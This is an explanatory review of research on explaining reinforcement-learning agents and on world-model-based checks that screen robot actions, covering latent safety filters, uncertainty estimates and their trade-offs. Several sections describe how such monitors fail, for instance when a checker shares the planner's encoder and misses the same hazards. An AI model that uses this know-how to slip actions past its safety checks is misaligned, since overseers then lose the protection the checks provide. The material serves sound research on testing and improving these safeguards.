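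The researchers tested whether the pictures help people. Four agents had each learned to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simulated kitchen that never changed. They overfitted the agents so the agents would fail when something in the kitchen changed. Seventy participants watched the failures and tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the reverse model's picture for each snapshot.

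| What changed in the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The effect is large, and the participants with pictures took no longer to answer. But the agents had only ever seen one version of each kitchen, so the reverse model would tend to draw that version. The pictures may have helped simply because participants could look for the difference between two images. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked equally well, but the comparison group didn't get one. Singh and colleagues hope that such pictures will let users steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

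### Which model errors caused a failure?

A policy can do well in the world model it trained on and badly in the real environment because the two differ. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues look for the steps at which these differences reduced the reward. They take an episode that went badly in the real environment and rerun it, replacing what happened at some of the steps with what the world model predicts. If a replacement recovers lost reward, the difference at that step was one of the causes of the poor result.

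Because errors can interact, the method divides the blame using Shapley values, a standard way of sharing credit among the players in a game. Suppose two errors, A and B, together lower an agent's score by six points. Correcting only A recovers two points, correcting only B recovers three, and correcting both recovers all six. Correcting A therefore adds two points on its own and three once B is fixed, so A's share of the blame is the average, 2.5. By the same calculation, B's share is 3.5.

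An episode of T steps has 2ᵀ possible sets of corrections, too many to try. The method therefore splits the episode in half, discards any half to which it assigns no blame, and keeps splitting what remains until it reaches single steps. This works if few steps matter and their effects don't cancel out.

In one test, an agent that scored 21 in Pong scored only 15 when the screen occasionally went black. The method traced the whole loss to two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311. The first didn't lead to a lost point until about step 600, so anyone who checked only the moments just before a lost point could have missed it. In episodes of 3,000 steps, the method found the harmful blackouts with 156 reruns, while the same calculation without the repeated splitting failed even with 5,000.

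None of these tests used a learned world model. The ordinary game served as the world model, and the game with blackouts served as reality. When a rerun diverged from the recorded episode, the altered game could supply the steps that followed. For a real robot, a world model would have to supply those steps too, and any errors in the model would affect them.

### An explanation can be right about the world and wrong about the agent

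The vacuum cleaner's policy is to move whenever its current cell is clean, so it would have moved right even if cell 2 had been clean. Its owner might wrongly conclude that it moved right because cell 2 was dirty. A perfect model of the environment would support this conclusion, since moving right leads to a cleaner floor.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the agent's choice depended on. A common test is whether the explanatory model can predict the agent's actions. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learned causal graphs from recordings of trained agents. Their model correctly predicted 86 percent of the agent's actions in a small strategy game, compared with 80 percent for a decision tree that didn't use a graph. In a pole-balancing task, the decision tree did better, predicting 94 percent to their model's 91 percent. Zhang and colleagues say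 their graphs are meant to match an agent's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning.

A model can predict an agent's actions well but explain them unfaithfully when two variables always agree, like the dirt in cell 1 and the warning lamp. If the policy used the lamp, a model based on the dirt would still predict every recorded action.

It is also hard to tell afterwards what outcome an agent was aiming for. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, consider agents that learn each action's value, the return they can expect from it. In their example, an agent can take either of two branches, and each leads to a reward of 2 if the agent then makes the right move. The starting state therefore has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent plans to take, so the value alone isn't enough to identify the plan.

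The proof applies to explanations derived from values alone. Someone who also has the policy and an accurate model of the environment can simulate which branch the agent takes. But the simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. It stopped taking cards too early because its learned values overestimated the risk of going over 21. An accurate simulation would give the true risk, so it would not explain why the agent stopped early.

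Their solution is to record the agent's expectations during training. Each time the agent updates the value of an action, the method makes a matching update to a table H, which estimates how often each state and action will follow, with later ones counting for less. If R(x) is the reward for a state–action pair x, then

Q(s, a) = Σₓ H(s, a, x) R(x),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. The table therefore shows exactly which expected events make up each value. The guarantee holds when the values and H are stored as tables that start at zero, but not for deep networks.

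An agent that searches with its world model before each action is easier to explain, because the predictions it compared can be saved. Dreamer's actor doesn't search when it acts, so there are no such predictions to save. Dreamer's world model also changes during training, so a rollout from the finished model might show a good reason for a habit the actor learned from an earlier, less accurate version.

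### What do users gain?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people understand it, and people are poor judges of whether they do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, including losing a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

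| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing. The reward forecast did well for one goal, losing a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy, and they were often overconfident. With the description of the next action, their answers were less accurate when they felt more confident. None of the four methods used a causal graph, so the study doesn't show how well causal chains would do. Still, its results are a reason to measure what people can do with an explanation instead of asking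 whether they liked it.

By that standard, the best evidence for causal explanations is still the improvement in predictions that Madumal and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues didn't test their causal chains on users. In a study that Zhang and colleagues call exploratory, eight experienced players of strategy games gave eight correct predictions out of eight with a causal graph and four out of eight with a standard display of feature importance. The two conditions also differed in that the players could look back at earlier states only when they didn't have the graph.

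More trust isn't necessarily a benefit either. In the coffee study, participants who saw the generated pictures reported more trust, although the researchers had built the agents to fail. The questions were about "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports rather than the robot. If they were rating the robot, the explanations increased their trust in an agent they had just watched fail four times.

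## Can a world model catch a bad action before it is carried out?

A robot can use its world model to explain an action after taking it, and also to reject an action beforehand if the predicted result looks wrong. In such a plausibility check, the robot can ask four questions. Suppose it is about to push a full cup left across a table.

| Question | A prediction that should fail | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
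| Is the result physically possible? | The cup vanishes. | Score the change with a model trained on videos |
| Could this action cause it? | The cup moves right. | Recover the action from the predicted change and compare |
| Is the result acceptable? | The cup falls off the edge. | Apply a learned test for success or failure |
| Is the model competent to judge? | The cup slides normally, but the table is wet and the model has only seen dry ones. | Compare several models, or compare predictions with what then happens |

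A robot that checked only whether the result was possible would allow a push that sent the cup off the edge, because a falling cup is possible.

### Possible results and matching actions

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, separate the first two questions with Bayes' rule. For a given state s and action a,

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s) P(a | s, s′).

State plausibility, P(s′ | s), is how likely the next state is when the action is unknown. A network can learn it from ordinary videos, which are plentiful but have no action labels. Action reachability, P(a | s, s′), is how well the action fits the change from s to s′. An inverse model learns it from robot recordings by inferring the action from the states before and after it.

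Recovering an action can be easier than predicting its full result. An inverse model can infer which way the robot pushed from the gripper and the cup alone, whereas a world model has to predict the whole scene. Liu and colleagues therefore give their inverse model a learned mask that hides irrelevant features. In a small grid world, they trained both kinds of model with six objects and tested them with up to 14. The world model's accuracy fell quickly as objects were added, but the inverse model's stayed stable.

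A mismatch between the recovered action and the proposed one isn't always an error. In the vacuum world, Left and Suck both change nothing when the robot is in cell 1 and the cell is clean, so no inverse model can tell them apart. A sensible check would test whether the proposed action could have produced the outcome.

World Action Verifier uses the two factors to choose training data, not to block actions. It generates several plausible future states, infers an action that should lead to each, and uses the world model to predict the result of that action. The robot then carries out the action whose predicted result is furthest from the intended state, because data from that action will probably improve the world model most. Across nine simulated tasks, this roughly doubled the world model's data efficiency and raised the performance of policies trained with it by about 22 percent.

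These gains don't show how well the method would screen a robot's actions. Liu and colleagues start from a plausible state and run the world model last, because a world model that runs first may predict an unrealistic state, and the inverse model is also unreliable on such states. A check on a proposed action has to start from that action, so it would have to run the world model first.

### Verify2Act: testing plans against a goal

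*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks whole plans before a robot arm starts moving. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, proposes three plans for an instruction such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block". A world model predicts, in a latent space, the scene after each step. A critic then scores whether each predicted scene follows sensibly from the one before, and whether the last one satisfies the instruction. If no plan passes, GPT-4o can try again up to twice. If every attempt fails, the robot still carries out the best plan found.

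The researchers tested this on six tasks with coloured blocks, ten times each. They compared it with the language model alone and with two other world models, one that generates images and an existing latent model called RLA-WM.

| Method | Task success | Correct plans | Time per planning call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 53.3% | 93.3% | 3.4 s |
| Image-generating world model | 46.7% | 93.3% | 30.0 s |
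| RLA-WM | 61.7% | 95.0% | 28.4 s |
| Verify2Act | 83.3% | 100% | 24.0 s |

Verify2Act raised task success by 30 percentage points over the language model alone. Catching bad plans can explain at most 6.7 of those points, because 93.3 percent of the language model's plans were already correct. Most of the gain came from fewer slips in grasping and placing blocks. Individual movements succeeded 82.5 percent of the time with Verify2Act and 69.2 percent with the language model alone, even though all the methods used the same routines for them. The check may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, but with only 60 attempts per method, luck could also explain part of the difference.

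With RLA-WM, passing the check did not predict success. Verified plans succeeded 59 percent of the time and unverified plans 67 percent, though the samples were too small to show that verified plans were worse. The check never approved 38 percent of the plans, but only 5 percent of all plans were incorrect, so at least 33 percent were correct plans that it failed to approve.

Checking had more room to help on a harder simulated task, assembling nuts in a cluttered scene. Success rose from 17 percent with the language model alone to 58 percent with Verify2Act, but only 62 percent of the plans that the critic accepted succeeded. With the image-generating model, 79 percent of accepted plans succeeded, but each rollout took 5.1 seconds instead of 0.08.

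### Refusing actions that make failure unavoidable

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres from a wall, hasn't crashed yet, but nothing the driver does can prevent it. A safety filter tries to refuse the earlier action that led there. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a way to do this with a world model's latent states. A classifier gives each latent state z a score l(z), which is negative if the state is a failure, such as a spilled drink. The system then learns a value V that approximately satisfies

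V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest score the robot would reach on the safest path available, so a negative V means that every path leads to failure. If V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold, the filter lets the planner's action through. Otherwise the robot takes the safest action instead. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change what counts as failure while the robot is running, by giving the filter an image of the outcome to avoid.

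The filter learns V from the world model's rollouts, so the model's mistakes carry over to V. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model trained on data that never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its rollout showed the car jumping to a safe position outside. A filter trained on such rollouts would learn that entering the zone was safe.

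### Can the model judge this situation?

Seo and colleagues treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. They pool the predictions, calculate the entropy (spread) of the pooled distribution, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. The subtraction keeps ordinary randomness from counting as ignorance. If every network predicts a 50 percent chance that a mug will slip, the disagreement is zero. If half the networks predict a 100 percent chance and half predict zero, the pooled chance is still 50 percent, but the disagreement is large.

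In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41 percent of attempts with no filter, 30 percent with the ordinary filter and 20 percent when the filter also used disagreement. But adding disagreement raised the share of actions the filter overrode from 7 to 38 percent, and the share of attempts left unfinished from 1 to 8 percent. A filter that used the total variation in the predictions, without removing ordinary randomness, cut failures slightly further, to 18 percent, but left 28 percent of attempts unfinished.

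Disagreement between the networks can stay low even when they are all wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The training data contained nothing like this, so the networks made similar, wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

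Cao and Bansal instead measure prediction error by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. Their filter considers every latent state within a certain distance of the next prediction and uses the lowest V among them. The distance grows, up to a limit, when recent errors are large and shrinks when they are small. The error jumped when the car entered the zone, and the car turned away in time.

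They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but the robot had 67 milliseconds available. The method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so its warning comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible, as when a single push slides the cup on the wet table off the edge.

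### When to stop following a plan

A similar comparison can show when a robot's current plan has stopped working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, use a model that predicts up to 64 actions and the video that should result. As the robot moves, a small network uses the latest camera image, the predicted video, the remaining actions and the instruction to decide whether the robot should continue or make a new plan. The network was trained on successful attempts, failed attempts and recordings with artificially corrupted actions. Each check takes 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for a rival method that runs the large model again.

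On 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded 88.2 percent of the time with the check, and 87.4 percent of the time when the same model always carried out all 64 actions before replanning. The check made a bigger difference on six tasks with a real two-armed robot.

| When the real robot replans | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| After every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84.4 s |
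| After every 64 actions | 61.7% | 38.8 s |
| When the check fails, or after 64 actions | 75.0% | 41.1 s |

This check runs while the robot is carrying out a plan, and some damage may occur before the robot replans. The same model produces the new plan, so the check helps only if that model can plan better from a new observation of the scene.

### Shared blind spots

Checks that use the robot's own model are fast and need few resources, but they share the model's weaknesses. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 systems that score robot behaviour, including human judges, written rules and learned models. Judgments that came earlier and needed fewer resources were generally weaker evidence that the robot had done the task properly. Scores from the robot's own model needed the fewest resources, but the model can give a high score to a failure it doesn't recognise.

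*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three filters that can refuse a planner's actions. The planner steers a ball through a maze with a block at a random position. The block is visible in the camera images, but the planner's encoder drops it from the latent state. The first filter uses the planner's latent state, the second uses a world model trained to predict safety as well as the next state, and the third has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. If a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

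A hazard here is an action after which the ball touches a wall or the block, even if it brakes. Each filter uses a threshold, calibrated on hazards held out of its training, that should let through 2 percent of new hazards.

| Filter's encoder | All hazards approved | Block hazards approved | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's, also trained on safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
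| Separate | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters were close to the 2 percent target overall, but the one that used the planner's encoder approved 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. This had little effect on its overall rate, presumably because walls caused most of the hazards. The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter with the planner's encoder gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified 86 percent of the pairs correctly.

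False alarms also kept the planner from reaching some goals. Without a filter, it reached 72 percent of the goals that weren't blocked off, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder cut collisions to 7 percent without reducing the share of goals reached. With the planner's own encoder, collisions fell to 4 percent, but the planner reached only 39 percent of those goals because the filter kept stopping it.

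All three filters learned from the same recordings, so the problem in this case was the shared encoder, not the shared data. A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information that was never in the recordings, such as the slippery zone or the ice that only the driver could see.

Comparing predictions with later observations has a similar limit if the comparison uses the planner's encoder. If the encoder leaves the block out of both the predicted and the observed latent states, the two can match even as the ball rolls towards the block. Errors shared by the planner and the checker are more dangerous when the planner searches for actions the model overrates, because the checker is likely to overrate the same actions.

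The best protection is probably a checker that gets some of its information from outside the world model. World Action Verifier learns which states are plausible from videos that go beyond the world model's robot data. In Verify2Act, the language model that proposes plans is separate from the world model that tests them. A contact sensor or a fixed speed limit would be even more independent, because neither relies on learned predictions.

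### How much causal knowledge each check needs

Judging whether a result is possible requires only association. A model trained on many videos can learn that cups don't vanish, even if it never learns what any action does.

Matching results to actions and filtering out unsafe actions both require a world model to predict the effects of actions correctly, which is the weakest of the three claims that a world model is causal. A safety filter must predict the effects of both the planner's action and the fallback action, even if the recordings contain few examples of either. Changing the forbidden outcome, as in *AnySafe*, requires nothing stronger, because the effects of actions stay the same.

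The stronger claim is that the model also predicts correctly when something other than the agent changes the environment. This matters when somebody wets the table or moves the block. Cao and Bansal's filter can detect such a change without identifying what changed, because the predictions stop matching the observations. But it can then only become more cautious in general. To predict how the cup will move on the wet table, the robot needs a model of how water affects friction.

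Judging whether a particular refusal was justified requires a counterfactual. Testers can estimate the average rate of false alarms without one, by running similar actions with the filter off and counting how many turn out to be safe.

### False approvals and false alarms

A check can be wrong by approving a bad action or by refusing a good one, and lowering one error rate usually raises the other. When Mootz and colleagues tightened the target for approved hazards from 2 to 0.2 percent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30 to 67 percent for the filter that used the planner's encoder, and from 16 to 28 percent for the filter with the separate encoder.

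Seo and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a region missing from its training data. The filter wrongly approved 5 percent of unsafe states and wrongly refused 7 percent of safe ones. Raising the disagreement threshold by 0.3 cut wrongful refusals to 2 percent but increased wrongful approvals to 57 percent, so a poorly chosen threshold can make a filter miss most unsafe states.

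The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how common hazards are. Out of 1,000 actions from the maze recordings, about 168 would be hazards. The filter with the planner's encoder would stop about 165 of them, but it would also refuse about 250 safe actions. If only one action in 1,000 were a hazard, the same error rates would produce about 300 false alarms for every hazard stopped, and an operator might switch the filter off.

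Other studies report how often approved actions fail, which differs from the share of bad actions approved. Wang and colleagues ran the same simulated tasks with and without their check, using the same random seeds. Without the check, 77.8 percent of runs failed when it would have called for a new plan, compared with 31.6 percent when it would have let the robot continue. The check was therefore informative.

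These rates come from specific tasks, and they may get worse when a planner chooses the actions. The 2 percent target in the maze is guaranteed only on average, and only if future hazards resemble those used for calibration, which came from random actions. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false approvals and false alarms separately, and searching for bad actions that a checker approves. They found that nobody in robotics had run such a search against a learned checker.
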